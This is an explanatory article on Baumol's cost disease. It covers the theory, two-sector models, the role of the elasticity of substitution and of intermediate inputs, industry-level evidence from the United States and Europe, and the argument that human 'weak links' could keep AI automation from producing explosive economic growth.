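# Baumol's cost disease as a limit on economic growth

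## What the cost disease is and why it matters for AI

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency for work whose productivity barely rises to become steadily more expensive because wages keep rising in the rest of the economy. It is named after William Baumol, an American economist who developed the idea with his Princeton colleague William Bowen in the mid-1960s, while they were studying the finances of theatres, orchestras, and opera and dance companies. Economists have since applied it to schools, hospitals and city governments. More recently, they have used it to argue that artificial intelligence could take over most work without making the economy grow extraordinarily fast.

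### Why a concert keeps getting dearer

Baumol and Bowen wanted to explain why performing companies kept running deficits that got worse as the country got richer. They blamed the way people produce a live performance, rather than lavish productions or union demands. Naked Keynesianism's *Baumol's Cost Disease and Healthcare* (2013) quotes their original examples. A violinist in a Schubert quartet plays about as much Schubert per hour as ever, and it is hard to stage *Henry IV, Part I* with fewer actors. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, used a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour in any century. Playing it twice as fast would halve the labour, but Baumol expected critics and audience to object.

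Productivity here means output per hour of work, such as loaves per baker-hour. *Performing Arts* (Baumol and Bowen, 1966) contrasted the American economy as a whole, where productivity had grown by roughly 2% a year for half a century, with concert performance, where it could hardly grow at all. Baumol attributed the difference to what the customer is paying for. Someone buying an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting the hours. In teaching or live music, the labour is itself the product. Parents, for example, judge a school partly by how small its classes are, and smaller classes mean lower productivity on the crudest measure, pupils taught per teacher-hour.

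Activities like making air conditioners belong to the progressive sector, where output per hour rises steadily, while activities like performing a quintet belong to the stagnant sector, where it rises slowly or not at all. Baumol thought the difference was a matter of degree. He pointed out that the jet airliner had raised the productivity of a New York professor going to California to give a lecture.

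Musicians' pay rises even though they are no more productive than musicians were generations ago, because orchestras compete with other employers for workers. Suppose car plants learn to make more cars per hour. They can then pay more per hour without charging more per car, and wages rise as they compete for workers. If an orchestra's pay stood still for decades while pay elsewhere multiplied, it would risk losing musicians. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* gives the example of a cellist who gives up music for a better-paying job, though the bigger loss would probably be the teenagers who never take up the cello professionally. So the orchestra raises its pay too. The car plant's extra output offsets its higher wages, but the orchestra gives no more concerts than before, so the whole raise goes into the cost of a performance.

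The cost disease does not require musicians to earn as much as car workers. Their pay only has to move in the same direction over the long run, and Baumol allowed that it could lag for some time. The cost disease does not depend on inflation either. If all money wages were frozen, a concert would keep its price while cars got cheaper, so the price of a concert relative to a car would still rise.

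*Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) illustrates this with Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which takes four players 40 minutes to perform, or about 2.66 hours of labour.

| | 1826 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per performance | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Average hourly wage, adjusted for inflation | $1.14 | $26.44 |
| Labour cost of one performance | $3.02 | $70.33 |

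The performance became 23 times as expensive, even though the performance itself stayed the same. The calculation uses production workers' wages rather than violinists', so the dollar amounts are only rough, but using musicians' wages would not change the ratio much.

The table can also be read in terms of hours worked. A worker on the average wage had to work 2.66 hours to pay for the quartet's labour in both 1826 and 2010. Measured this way, the concert's price did not rise, while most other things became cheaper. This is why Helland and Tabarrok dislike the word "disease" and prefer "Baumol effect". A society that produces more of everything else per hour can still afford every concert it used to buy, and more. Baumol (2006) took much the same view in *The Arts in the "New Economy"*, arguing that without rapid growth elsewhere there would be no cost disease worth mentioning, and that the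 same growth supplies the means to pay for it.

### Dearer, a bigger share, slower growth

People use "cost disease" for three different claims: that the output of stagnant sectors becomes relatively more expensive, that it takes a rising share of spending, and that overall economic growth slows as a result. Moving from each claim to the next requires a further assumption, which is easy to overlook.

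Baumol called the claim about prices a tautology. If a car takes fewer hours of labour to make every year and a quartet takes just as many to perform, the price of the quartet measured in cars must rise. The only other assumption is that the labour market is competitive enough for money prices to follow.

The claim about spending is different, as an invented example shows. Suppose a haircut and a shirt each take an hour of work and cost $10, and a household with $200 to spend buys ten of each. Some years later, wages have doubled and the household has $400 to spend. A shirt now takes half an hour to make, so it still costs $10. A haircut still takes an hour, so it costs $20. The share of its budget that the household spends on haircuts now depends on how many of each it buys.

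That depends on how willing the household is to accept fewer haircuts in exchange for more clothes. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two things used when their relative price changes by one per cent. For left and right shoes σ is zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever the price of each. For petrol from two filling stations on the same corner it is very high. Two things are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

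| | Haircuts | Shirts | Haircuts' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After, if σ = 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 67% |
| After, if σ = 1 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| After, if σ = 2 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 33% |

The relative price of haircuts doubles in all three "after" rows, but their share of spending rises in one, stays the same in another and falls in the last. So services can become relatively more expensive without taking up a growing share of the economy.

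The row for σ = 1 also shows why it is important to distinguish a sector's share of spending from its share of real output. Haircuts take half the household's money before and after. But at the old prices, which is roughly how real output is measured, they fall from half of the household's consumption to a third. A sector can also keep the same share of real output while growing to take up most of the household's spending.

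Baumol saw both outcomes in 1967. Retailing and higher education were taking a growing share of Americans' spending, because people kept buying them as prices rose. Fully staffed stately homes had almost disappeared, and the theatre was losing its audience. He also worked through an intermediate case, in which the ratio of spending between the two sectors stays constant while the stagnant sector's share of real output falls towards zero.

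Two complications make it harder to estimate σ from historical data. First, people who become richer may want more schooling or medical care even at unchanged prices. Helland and Tabarrok stress that this income effect would raise the share of spending on such services even if productivity grew equally fast in every sector. Second, the progressive sector sometimes produces a replacement for the stagnant sector's output, such as a recording that lets millions hear the quartet for almost nothing. But a concert ticket costs around $100 and a download of the same piece $10 or less, and Helland and Tabarrok take this gap as a sign that the two are not even close substitutes for at least some listeners.

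The claim that the cost disease slows growth depends on the claim that stagnant sectors take a rising share of spending. Statisticians calculate an economy's productivity growth roughly by averaging growth across its sectors, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose productivity rises by 2% a year in shirt-making and not at all in haircutting. If haircuts are half of spending, total productivity grows by 1% a year. If their share rises to two thirds, growth falls to about 0.7%, and this fall is a growth drag. If the household instead responds to the same price change by switching to shirts, and haircuts fall to one third of spending, growth rises to about 1.3%. Even when the stagnant share rises, total growth slows only if productivity growth in shirt-making doesn't speed up enough to compensate. Baumol's 1967 equations produce a slowdown under particular conditions, so whether the result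 applies to real economies depends on whether they meet those conditions.

Most modern work on growth drag uses total factor productivity (TFP), which is broader than output per hour because it measures output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery buys a second oven, keeps the same staff and bakes a quarter more bread, its output per hour of work rises by a quarter. But if ovens account for a third of its costs, doubling them also raises its combined input by about a quarter. Its TFP stays the same, since the bakery has added equipment without getting better at turning equipment and labour into bread.

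### The argument carried over to AI

Suppose that AI systems and robots come to do nearly every task in the economy, and do them better and more cheaply each year, while people keep a few tasks and improve at them slowly. The stagnant sector would then consist of those remaining tasks, perhaps signatures and physical inspections, scattered through every industry, rather than whole industries such as theatre or nursing. If the machines' output cannot fully substitute for these tasks, they limit total output and take a growing share of spending. Aghion, Jones and Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the desktop computer as a precedent. It holds 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100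 million times as productive, partly because somebody still has to decide which calculation to run. As in the haircut example, the argument requires σ between tasks to be below one; rising prices for human work would not be enough on their own.

The weak links are supposed to prevent explosive growth, a phrase with two meanings. One is growth above a set rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the output of all countries together. The summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), compares this with growth since 1900 of about 3% a year, which doubled the world economy every 20 to 30 years. At 30% it would double every two or three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*,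 keep the 30% threshold but measure growth from the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound after a disaster does not count.

Growth theorists tend to use the other meaning, which is mathematical. An economy explodes if its output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen when each doubling comes faster than the one before. If the first takes 16 years, the next 8, then 4, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 32 years. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) uses the word this way. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type II" explosion, and use "Type I" for growth rates that rise without limit but stay finite at every date. They read the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as predicting Type I.

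Growth can be explosive in one sense but not the other. An economy that grows at a steady 35% a year forever passes Davidson's test but never explodes in the mathematical sense. An economy heading for a mathematical explosion can grow at an ordinary pace for decades beforehand. Two people can therefore expect much the same from the next twenty years and still disagree about whether AI will bring explosive growth.

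Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes the dispute as between economists, who take weak links seriously, and AI researchers and executives, who expect large effects within decades or even years. This is roughly right. Jones and Tonetti give the leading current statement of the weak-links view, and the economist Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), sides with them for the medium term. Daron Acemoglu of MIT is even more sceptical about the near future and estimates that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to TFP growth over a decade.

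On the other side, Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth over the same period. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

But economists, including Aghion and his co-authors, built some of the models in which growth explodes, so the disagreement does not divide neatly by profession. Even in Jones and Tonetti's own model, incomes can become infinite once machines take over the last weak links. Much of the disagreement is about how long that takes and how much the remaining human tasks hold back everything else in the meantime.

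## Baumol's model and the conditions under which growth slows

In 1967 Baumol turned the argument into a model with two sectors and one input, labour. He considered only one premise essential, that activities are stagnant or progressive because of how people have to carry them out, not because of accidents of history. For convenience, he also assumed that wages are the only cost, that workers in both sectors earn the same, and that their pay rises as fast as output per hour in the progressive sector.

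### The four propositions

Let haircuts stand for the stagnant sector and shirts for the progressive one, as in the earlier example. Out of a fixed workforce L, L₁ people cut hair and L₂ people make shirts. Their output in year t is

Y₁ = aL₁ haircuts

Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt) shirts

where a and b are constants and r is the growth rate of output per shirt-maker. The factor e^(rt) is continuous compounding. At r = 3% it reaches about 4.5 after 50 years and 20 after 100. Everyone earns a wage of We^(rt).

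Baumol's first proposition is that the cost of a haircut rises without limit while the cost of a shirt stays constant. Each barber produces *a* haircuts, so a haircut costs *We^(rt)/a*. Each shirt-maker produces *be^(rt)* shirts, so a shirt costs *W/b*, because the growth in pay and the growth in output cancel. A haircut therefore costs *(b/a)e^(rt)* shirts. This ratio does not depend on the wage, so it holds however fast pay rises.

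The second proposition covers customers who respond to prices. If they always divide their spending between haircuts and shirts in the same ratio, A, the ratio of barbers to shirt-makers must also be A, since wages are the only cost. The number of haircuts per shirt is then aA/(be^(rt)), which falls towards zero. Baumol concluded that the stagnant sector's output tends to decline and may eventually vanish, but his example shows only a decline relative to shirts. The number of barbers never changes, so people get as many haircuts as ever, as in the σ = 1 row of the earlier table. The number of haircuts would fall only if customers reacted more strongly to the price.

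Baumol then took the opposite case, in which the two outputs stay in fixed proportion. He thought this might happen because a government subsidises the stagnant service, because buyers hardly react to its price, or because they want more of it as they get richer. If haircuts per shirt are constant while each shirt-maker produces more and more, the ratio of barbers to shirt-makers has to grow as fast as shirt productivity:

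L₁/L₂ = Ke^(rt)

If K is the ratio of barbers to shirt-makers at the start, barbers' share of the workforce at time t is Ke^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt)) and shirt-makers' share is 1/(1 + Ke^(rt)). The third proposition is that barbers' share approaches 100% over time and shirt-makers' share approaches zero.

The fourth is the one about growth. Baumol added the two outputs together using fixed weights. With the labour shares above, the total is proportional to e^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt)). The top of this fraction grows at rate r and the bottom at rate rKe^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt)). Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves

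growth of total output = r/(1 + Ke^(rt))

which is simply r multiplied by the share of workers who still make shirts. With r = 3% and equal numbers of barbers and shirt-makers at the start (K = 1), it gives the following.

| Years from start | Stagnant share of labour | Growth per year | Total output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.55% | 1.64 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.14% | 1.91 |

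Total output never quite doubles. Half the workforce cut hair at the start, so even if everyone became a barber there would be only twice as many haircuts, and the number of shirts can rise only in proportion to the number of haircuts.

Growth slows in Baumol's model because people want more haircuts whenever they get more shirts. If they were content with the same number of haircuts as before, barbers would stay at half the workforce, shirt output would rise by 3% a year indefinitely, and haircuts would still take half of all spending. Baumol warned city governments that even a constant level of schooling and policing would cost them more dollars every year, but in his model that cost rises no faster than total income.

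### What happens at other values of σ

Fixed proportions and fixed spending ratios are the cases σ = 0 and σ = 1. For any constant σ, each 1% rise in the relative price of a haircut raises the ratio of spending on haircuts to spending on shirts by (1 − σ)%. The relative price rises at rate r. With wages as the only cost, spending and labour move together, and the ratio of barbers to shirt-makers is

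L₁/L₂ = Ke^((1 − σ)rt)

Total growth, with each sector weighted by its current share of spending, becomes r/(1 + Ke^((1 − σ)rt)). Setting σ to zero gives the 1967 formula. The next table again uses r = 3% and K = 1, so every row starts with the stagnant sector at 50% of spending and total growth at 1.5%.

| σ | Stagnant share after 50 years | Stagnant share after 100 years | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years |
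|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 95% | 0.55% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 82% | 0.96% | 0.55% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 5% | 2.45% | 2.86% |

With σ at 0.5, the economy goes through the same stages as with σ at zero, but takes twice as long. At 0.9, it takes ten times as long, and barbers don't reach 82% of the workforce for 500 years. Growth eventually falls to zero for any σ below one, but forecasting growth over the next few decades requires knowing how far below one σ is.

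Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, extended this reasoning to any number of industries and added capital. In their model, the gap in employment growth between two consumer industries equals (1 − σ) times the gap in their TFP growth, and employment grows faster in the industry with slower TFP growth when σ is below one. An industry with intermediate TFP growth first gains workers from faster-improving industries and later loses them to slower ones. They note that manufacturing employment in 16 rich countries followed a shallow hump of this kind. In the end, only the consumer industry with the slowest TFP growth and the industry that makes capital goods employ anyone.

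The value of σ also depends on how sectors are defined. Ngai and Pissarides give the example of typewriters and word processors, which are close substitutes, so labour moves towards the one that improves faster. Broader groups, such as manufactured goods and personal services, may still be complements. Workers can then move towards progressive products within a group while labour overall moves towards stagnant groups.

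### Why capital changes the long-run result

Ngai and Pissarides find that total growth can stay constant while this happens, which seems to contradict Baumol. Part of the difference comes from their unit of measurement. They value all output in manufactured goods, and since a haircut is worth more shirts every year, the same haircut adds more to their total every year. León-Ledesma and Moro (2020) show how much the unit can matter in *The Rise of Services and Balanced Growth in Theory and Data*, which fits a similar model to the United States from 1950 to 2015. In the model, growth is steady when measured in capital goods, but growth per person falls from 2.31% to 1.96% a year over the period when measured the way national accountants measure GDP.

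The rest of the difference is real. In Ngai and Pissarides' model, capital goods keep getting cheaper, so workers in every industry, including the stagnant one, have more equipment each year. Real consumption per person grows by the average TFP growth of consumer industries, weighted by spending, plus a contribution from this extra equipment. If TFP rises by 2% a year in manufacturing and not at all in services, and capital earns a third of income, the extra equipment contributes 1% a year. Consumption then grows by 2% a year when households split their spending equally between manufactured goods and services. As services take over the whole budget, consumption growth falls to 1% a year and stays there.

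So growth slows but does not stop, provided that every industry can make equally good use of capital, as the model assumes. A hospital may come close to meeting this assumption by adding scanners, but a horn quintet does not by adding horns. For an activity that truly uses only labour, the 1967 result still holds.

### Adding income effects

The formulas so far leave out the income effect. Suppose each 1% rise in income raises the demand for haircuts relative to shirts by η%. The ratio of spending on haircuts to spending on shirts then grows at about

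(1 − σ)r + ηg

where g is the growth rate of income. The stagnant share can now rise even if σ is above one. Take r = 3%, σ = 1.2 and η = 0.5, with income growing by 1.5% a year at the start. Higher prices reduce the spending ratio by 0.6% a year, but higher incomes raise it by 0.75%, so the stagnant share creeps up.

The stagnant share does not rise for ever, because a larger share slows growth, which weakens the income effect. When haircuts reach 60% of spending, income is growing by only 1.2% a year. The income effect has then fallen to 0.6%, the two forces cancel, and growth stays at 1.2%. Valentinyi, Herrendorf and Duernecker reach a similar conclusion with a model that distinguishes between different kinds of services. Stagnant services never dominate the economy in their model because people can find substitutes for them. Fitting the model to American data, they expect future shifts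 between sectors to reduce productivity growth by only about half as much as past shifts did.

Baumol (1985), in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, reported that American service output had, if anything, fallen slightly relative to manufacturing output, even though services employed a growing share of workers. This roughly matches the fixed output proportions in his 1967 model. Buyers may hardly respond to prices, or they may buy fewer services as prices rise, with rising incomes offsetting the effect. The two explanations fit the past about equally well, but they imply different futures because the income effect fades when growth slows, while an unwillingness to substitute persists.

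### Progressive activities that become stagnant

The model so far assumes that shirt-making improves at a constant rate, r. Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985), in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, introduced the idea of "asymptotic stagnancy" for activities that start out progressive but improve more and more slowly. Such an activity combines an input that rapidly gets cheaper with one that does not. As the first input gets cheaper, it makes up a shrinking share of total cost, until further improvements in it hardly affect the price of the product.

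Baumol's example was computing. It needs hardware, whose price was falling fast, and programming, which he counted as a handicraft like teaching. He cited estimates that the handicraft share of computing budgets rose from perhaps 20% at the beginning of the 1970s to about 80% by the end of the decade.

Suppose that each unit of computing takes a fixed amount of hardware and programming. For the budget to shift from 80% hardware and 20% programming to the reverse over the decade, the price of hardware must have fallen 16-fold relative to that of programming, or about 24% a year. At the beginning of the decade, this made computing as a whole about a fifth cheaper each year relative to programmers' pay. By the end, the same fall in hardware prices made it only about 5% cheaper each year, because hardware was only a fifth of the budget.

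Programming's share of costs approaches 100% even if the two inputs aren't used in fixed amounts, as long as the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below one. The closer σ is to one, the more slowly the share rises. The argument also assumes that programming remains a handicraft. Baumol expected computing to become more expensive relative to industrial products, but it won't if programmers' own productivity rises fast enough.

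As in the argument about AI, the stagnant work here is part of a fast-improving activity. Growth can therefore slow without any change in what consumers buy, because the progressive sector's rate of productivity growth, r, falls.

Baumol saw a further risk in research, which relies heavily on skilled labour and is a main source of productivity growth. Successful research raises productivity elsewhere. This makes research relatively more expensive, so people may do less of it. Growth would then weaken, or it might move in cycles if the response is delayed. How serious this risk is depends on whether firms and governments cut back on research when its price rises.

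### Stagnant industries that sell to other firms

Consumers buy haircuts directly, but accountants, lawyers, advertising agencies and cleaning companies do much of their work for other businesses. Oulton (1999) argued in *Must the growth rate decline?*, a Bank of England working paper, that this can reverse Baumol's conclusion.

He imagined an economy in which consumers buy only cars. Car makers employ workers and buy business services from firms that use only labour. TFP rises by 2% a year in car-making and by 0.5% in business services. It seems natural to calculate overall growth by averaging the two rates, weighted by employment. This gives 1.85% when 10% of workers are in business services, falling to 1.25% if that share rises to half.

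But this average is wrong. TFP growth of 2% in car-making means that car makers get 2% more cars from the same inputs, and those inputs include the accountants' work. A worker who leaves the car plant for an accountancy firm still contributes to cars, so the 2% still applies to what that worker does, and the 0.5% improvement in accountancy comes on top. Total growth is

2% + (share of workers in business services) × 0.5%

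It therefore rises from 2.05% to 2.25% as the share goes from 10% to 50%. Economists do the same sum for a whole economy with Domar weights. They multiply each industry's TFP growth by its sales as a fraction of the economy's final output. The weights add up to more than one because an industry that sells inputs counts both directly and through its customers. Oulton found that they added up to 1.35 for Britain in 1995.

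His result holds only if total factor productivity in business services is rising, however slowly. Otherwise, employing a larger share of workers there adds nothing to growth. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between business services and the car makers' own labour must also be above one, or the market won't move workers into business services.

The second condition makes the result less paradoxical. Accountancy improves slowly compared with car-making, but a car maker is choosing between buying accountancy and hiring labour. Pay rises faster than the price of accountancy, so accountancy becomes cheaper relative to labour. When σ is above one, firms shift towards accountancy, just as households with σ above one shift towards shirts. When σ is below one, workers move from accountancy firms into car plants, and growth falls back towards 2%.

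Oulton's formula also implies that the shift should be slow. The ratio of service workers to car workers grows at (σ − 1) times the growth of TFP in services. In the United States, Britain and France, finance and business services grew from around 3–4% of hours worked in 1950 to about 13% in 1996, so the equivalent ratio grew by roughly 3% a year. Oulton put the sector's TFP growth in Britain at 0.68% a year. His mechanism would produce the whole shift only if σ were about 5.5, which is very high, so something else probably drove most of it.

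Outsourcing is one possible explanation. If a factory's cleaners move to a contract cleaning firm and do the same work as before, business services grow only in the statistics. Oulton replied that relabelling could not explain why work had moved so consistently in one direction, and that firms presumably outsource because specialists organise the work better. That is plausible, but it suggests a one-time gain each time a firm outsources something, which does not permanently raise productivity growth.

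### Testing Oulton's conditions

Oulton calculated from British data that the growing weight of finance and business services raised TFP growth by 0.08 percentage points a year between 1979 and 1995. Hartwig and Krämer (2017), in *The Growth Disease at 50*, repeated the calculation using EU KLEMS, a database of industry accounts for Europe and several other major economies. They found that the shift into finance, property and business services lowered Britain's TFP growth by 0.12 percentage points a year over the same period.

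The two calculations differ mainly because TFP in these services rose in Oulton's data but fell in the later data. Hartwig and Krämer found that TFP in business services fell in all six countries they studied: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. Oulton's argument requires both that these industries' weight rise and that their productivity grow, and only the first condition held in these countries.

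Oulton didn't believe the figures. Falling TFP would mean that firms were getting less efficient or forgetting what they knew, which he thought highly implausible in peacetime. Hartwig and Krämer answered that business-service firms are often too small to be efficient and face little competition. This would explain low productivity better than it explains decades of decline. They also conceded that the measurements are poor. Around 2000, 48% of European statistical offices were using unsuitable price indices for business services.

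When the negative TFP growth figures for finance and business services were replaced with zero, shifts between industries still reduced total TFP growth in every country except Germany. When business services were instead given the market sector's average growth rate, the effect was positive in France, Germany and Japan but remained negative in Italy, Britain and the United States. The main reason for the negative effect was that farming and manufacturing, where TFP was rising, had shrunk as a share of the economy in nearly every country.

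These corrections probably favor Oulton's argument too much, because Hartwig and Krämer raised productivity growth for services without lowering it for the firms that buy them. As Oulton himself explained, if statisticians understate how much accountants produce, they also understate how much accounting car makers use, and so overstate how productive the car makers are. A proper correction moves productivity growth from the car makers to the accountants and leaves the total about the same.

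In a 2001 interview that Hartwig and Krämer quote, Baumol called Oulton "absolutely right" about inputs, but maintained that a growing workforce in slow-improving industries still reduces growth if those industries sell final products. Hartwig and Krämer also cite a 2007 model by Hiroaki Sasaki in which firms and consumers both buy services, and growth declines in the long run however easily firms can replace their own labour with bought-in services. Unlike an accountant's work for a carmaker, a haircut or a concert does not become part of another product, so faster progress at a later stage of production cannot make up for its slow improvement.

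## What industry accounts show

Governments publish figures on output, prices, hours and equipment for dozens of industries, and economists use these accounts to measure growth drag directly. As before, total TFP growth is roughly a weighted sum of the industries' own TFP growth rates. The weights here are shares of value added, which is what an industry sells minus what it buys from other firms. Economists calculate this sum twice, once with each year's actual shares and once with the shares fixed at an early year's values. The difference shows how much the shift between industries has slowed TFP growth. Nordhaus (2002) calls the fixed-share sum the "pure productivity effect" and part of the effect of changing shares the "Baumol effect".

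Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year in shirt-making and not at all in haircutting, while haircuts rise steadily from 30% to 60% of spending over fifty years. Total growth falls from 1.4% to 0.8% a year and averages 1.1%. If the shares had not changed, growth would have stayed at 1.4%, so the average drag is 0.3 percentage points. An economist could also compare growth at the opening shares with growth at the closing shares, which gives a drag of 0.6 points. Published estimates use both methods, and this difference alone can make one estimate twice as large as another.

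The frozen-share sum takes each industry's growth rate as given, so it can be badly wrong when firms outsource. In Oulton's example economy of car makers and accountants, total growth rises from 2.05% to 2.25% as business services go from a tenth of the workforce to half. By then car makers' value added is only half of their sales, so a 2% improvement in car-making amounts to 4% of value added. Weighting that 4% by the car makers' old share of 90% and adding the accountants' small contribution gives frozen-share growth of 3.65%. This is 1.4 points above actual growth, so the shift appears to have slowed the economy even though it raised growth. Real outsourcing has been far milder, but the sum still overstates the drag wherever firms buy more from suppliers that improve slowly. Estimates of the drag based on value added are therefore probably somewhat too high.

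### Nordhaus's 67 industries

The best-known test of Baumol's claims is *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), in which the Yale economist William Nordhaus used accounts for 67 American industries from 1948 to 2001. Before calculating the drag on growth, he compared industries to test the steps that lead up to it. He checked whether prices rose more slowly where productivity rose faster, and what happened to output, hours and spending. He ran these tests on all 67 industries and again on 28 whose output statisticians can measure fairly well. Most of those 28 are in manufacturing, because a steel mill's output is easier to measure than a bank's.

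The data strongly support the claim about prices. Among the well-measured industries, one extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.965 points less price growth, so customers received nearly the whole gain. The industry's own workers received hardly any of it. *‘Baumol’s Diseases’* (Hartwig 2010), which applies the same tests to Switzerland, puts the average of Nordhaus's estimates for wages at about 0.04 points. Pay rose at much the same rate whether or not an industry's productivity was improving, as Baumol had assumed.

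People bought relatively more of what became cheaper, contrary to Baumol's assumption that the two sectors' outputs stay in fixed proportion. An extra percentage point of productivity growth went with about 0.76 points more growth in real output and 0.965 points less growth in prices. An industry's spending share depends on both price and quantity, so these effects nearly cancelled, and spending grew about 0.2 points more slowly. That link was only marginally significant.

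If the figures reflected only customers' reactions to prices, the elasticity of substitution (σ) would be about 0.8. At that value, the stagnant sector in the two-sector model takes five times as long to reach any given share as it does with fixed proportions. The estimate is rough, though. Rising incomes may have pushed spending towards stagnant services, which would make σ look lower than it is. Fast-growing sales may also help an industry become more productive, which would make σ look higher.

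Hours grew 0.26 points more slowly for each extra point of productivity growth, so labour moved towards stagnant industries. Within manufacturing, however, the faster-improving industries gained hours, possibly because many manufactured products are close substitutes, like Ngai and Pissarides's typewriters and word processors. This reversal also limits what we can infer from the well-measured industries about hospitals or government offices, which are hardly represented among them.

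Nordhaus found that shifts between industries had lowered total productivity growth. According to Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, his estimates of the reduction range from 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method. Without that reduction over the 53 years to 2001, productivity in 2001 would have been about 15% higher by the lowest estimate and about 60% higher by the highest.

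### A drag that grew and then shrank

Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2024), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, extended the accounts to 2019 with 63 industries. They held each industry's share at its 1948–52 average. They also adjusted hours for skill, so that an hour from a highly paid group of workers counts as more labour than one from a low-paid group. Without this adjustment, an industry that hires more graduates can look more productive when it is only using better-qualified labour.

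| Period | Actual TFP growth | With frozen shares | Drag on TFP growth | Drag on growth of output per adjusted hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–59 | 1.00% | 1.08% | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 1959–69 | 1.10% | 1.30% | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1969–79 | 0.35% | 0.53% | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| 1979–89 | 0.28% | 0.76% | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1989–99 | 0.50% | 0.84% | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25% | 0.51% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 2009–19 | 0.48% | 0.61% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
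| 1949–2019 | 0.57% | 0.81% | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The drags are in percentage points a year, and a negative number means the shift raised growth. Over the seventy years, TFP rose by 49%, but it would have risen by 76% if the shares had stayed constant.

Duernecker and colleagues call the shift in industry shares a major contributor to America's productivity slowdown. This explanation fits the 1980s much better than the 1970s. TFP growth fell by 0.75 percentage points between the 1960s and the 1970s, and it would have fallen by 0.77 points if industry shares had stayed fixed, so the decline came almost entirely from slower growth within industries. In the 1980s, growth would have partly recovered with fixed shares, but actual growth fell further.

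The drag has fallen since then, even though shares frozen around 1950 get further out of date every decade, partly because the progressive industries slowed down. Output per adjusted hour in goods industries (farming, mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities) grew by 1.84% a year over 1979–2019 but by only 0.73% over 2007–19. Growth in the fastest-improving services slowed from 2.00% to 1.05%, while the slowest stayed close to zero in both periods. Moving out of progressive industries lowers overall growth by less when their productivity is growing slowly, so the small drag of the 2010s was partly a sign of weaker growth in those industries.

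Shifts between industries reduce productivity growth less when economists measure productivity as output per adjusted hour rather than as TFP. Many industries with slow productivity growth already produce a lot per hour, so a worker who moves into one raises overall output per hour once. Many of them also add equipment faster than average, which raises output per hour without raising TFP. In the 1970s the shifts added 0.20 percentage points a year to productivity growth, an oddity that Duernecker and colleagues attribute to the jump in oil prices.

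They give several reasons why their estimates are lower than Nordhaus's. Their data include recent decades, when the drag was weak, and they adjust hours for skill. Nordhaus also compared shares at the start of the period with shares at the end, the method that gives the larger answer in the haircut example.

### Why stagnant services may not take over

Goods industries' share of American value added fell from 45% in 1947 to 20% in 2019. Most of the move from goods to services has therefore already happened, and any future drag on growth depends more on which services people buy. Duernecker and colleagues grouped 37 service industries by whether their productivity had grown faster or slower than the services average since the Second World War.

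The progressive group includes telecommunications, airlines, and wholesale and retail trade. Its productivity grew by 2.35% a year, faster than that of goods. Productivity in the stagnant group, which includes restaurants, law firms, hospitals, schools and most of government, grew by 0.33% a year. Unexpectedly, the industry that covers performing arts, spectator sports and museums counts as progressive, with growth of 1.46% a year, while computer systems design counts as stagnant, at 0.83%, though the latter fits Baumol's description of programming as a handicraft.

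The history of spending gives a clue about σ between stagnant and progressive services. Until around 1970, the price of stagnant services relative to progressive ones rose gradually, and so did relative spending on them. After 1970 their relative price rose faster, but the spending ratio levelled off. If the two groups were complements, the faster price rise should have pushed the ratio up faster. Duernecker and colleagues conclude that they are substitutes, and that people want proportionally more stagnant services as they get richer. This income effect was stronger than the price effect before 1970, and the price effect offset it afterwards.

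In the model built by Duernecker and colleagues, households first divide their spending between goods and services, which are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.27. They then divide the services budget between progressive and stagnant services, where σ is 1.03. The researchers prove that, with this second σ above one, the economy cannot end up dominated by stagnant services, whose productivity hardly grows.

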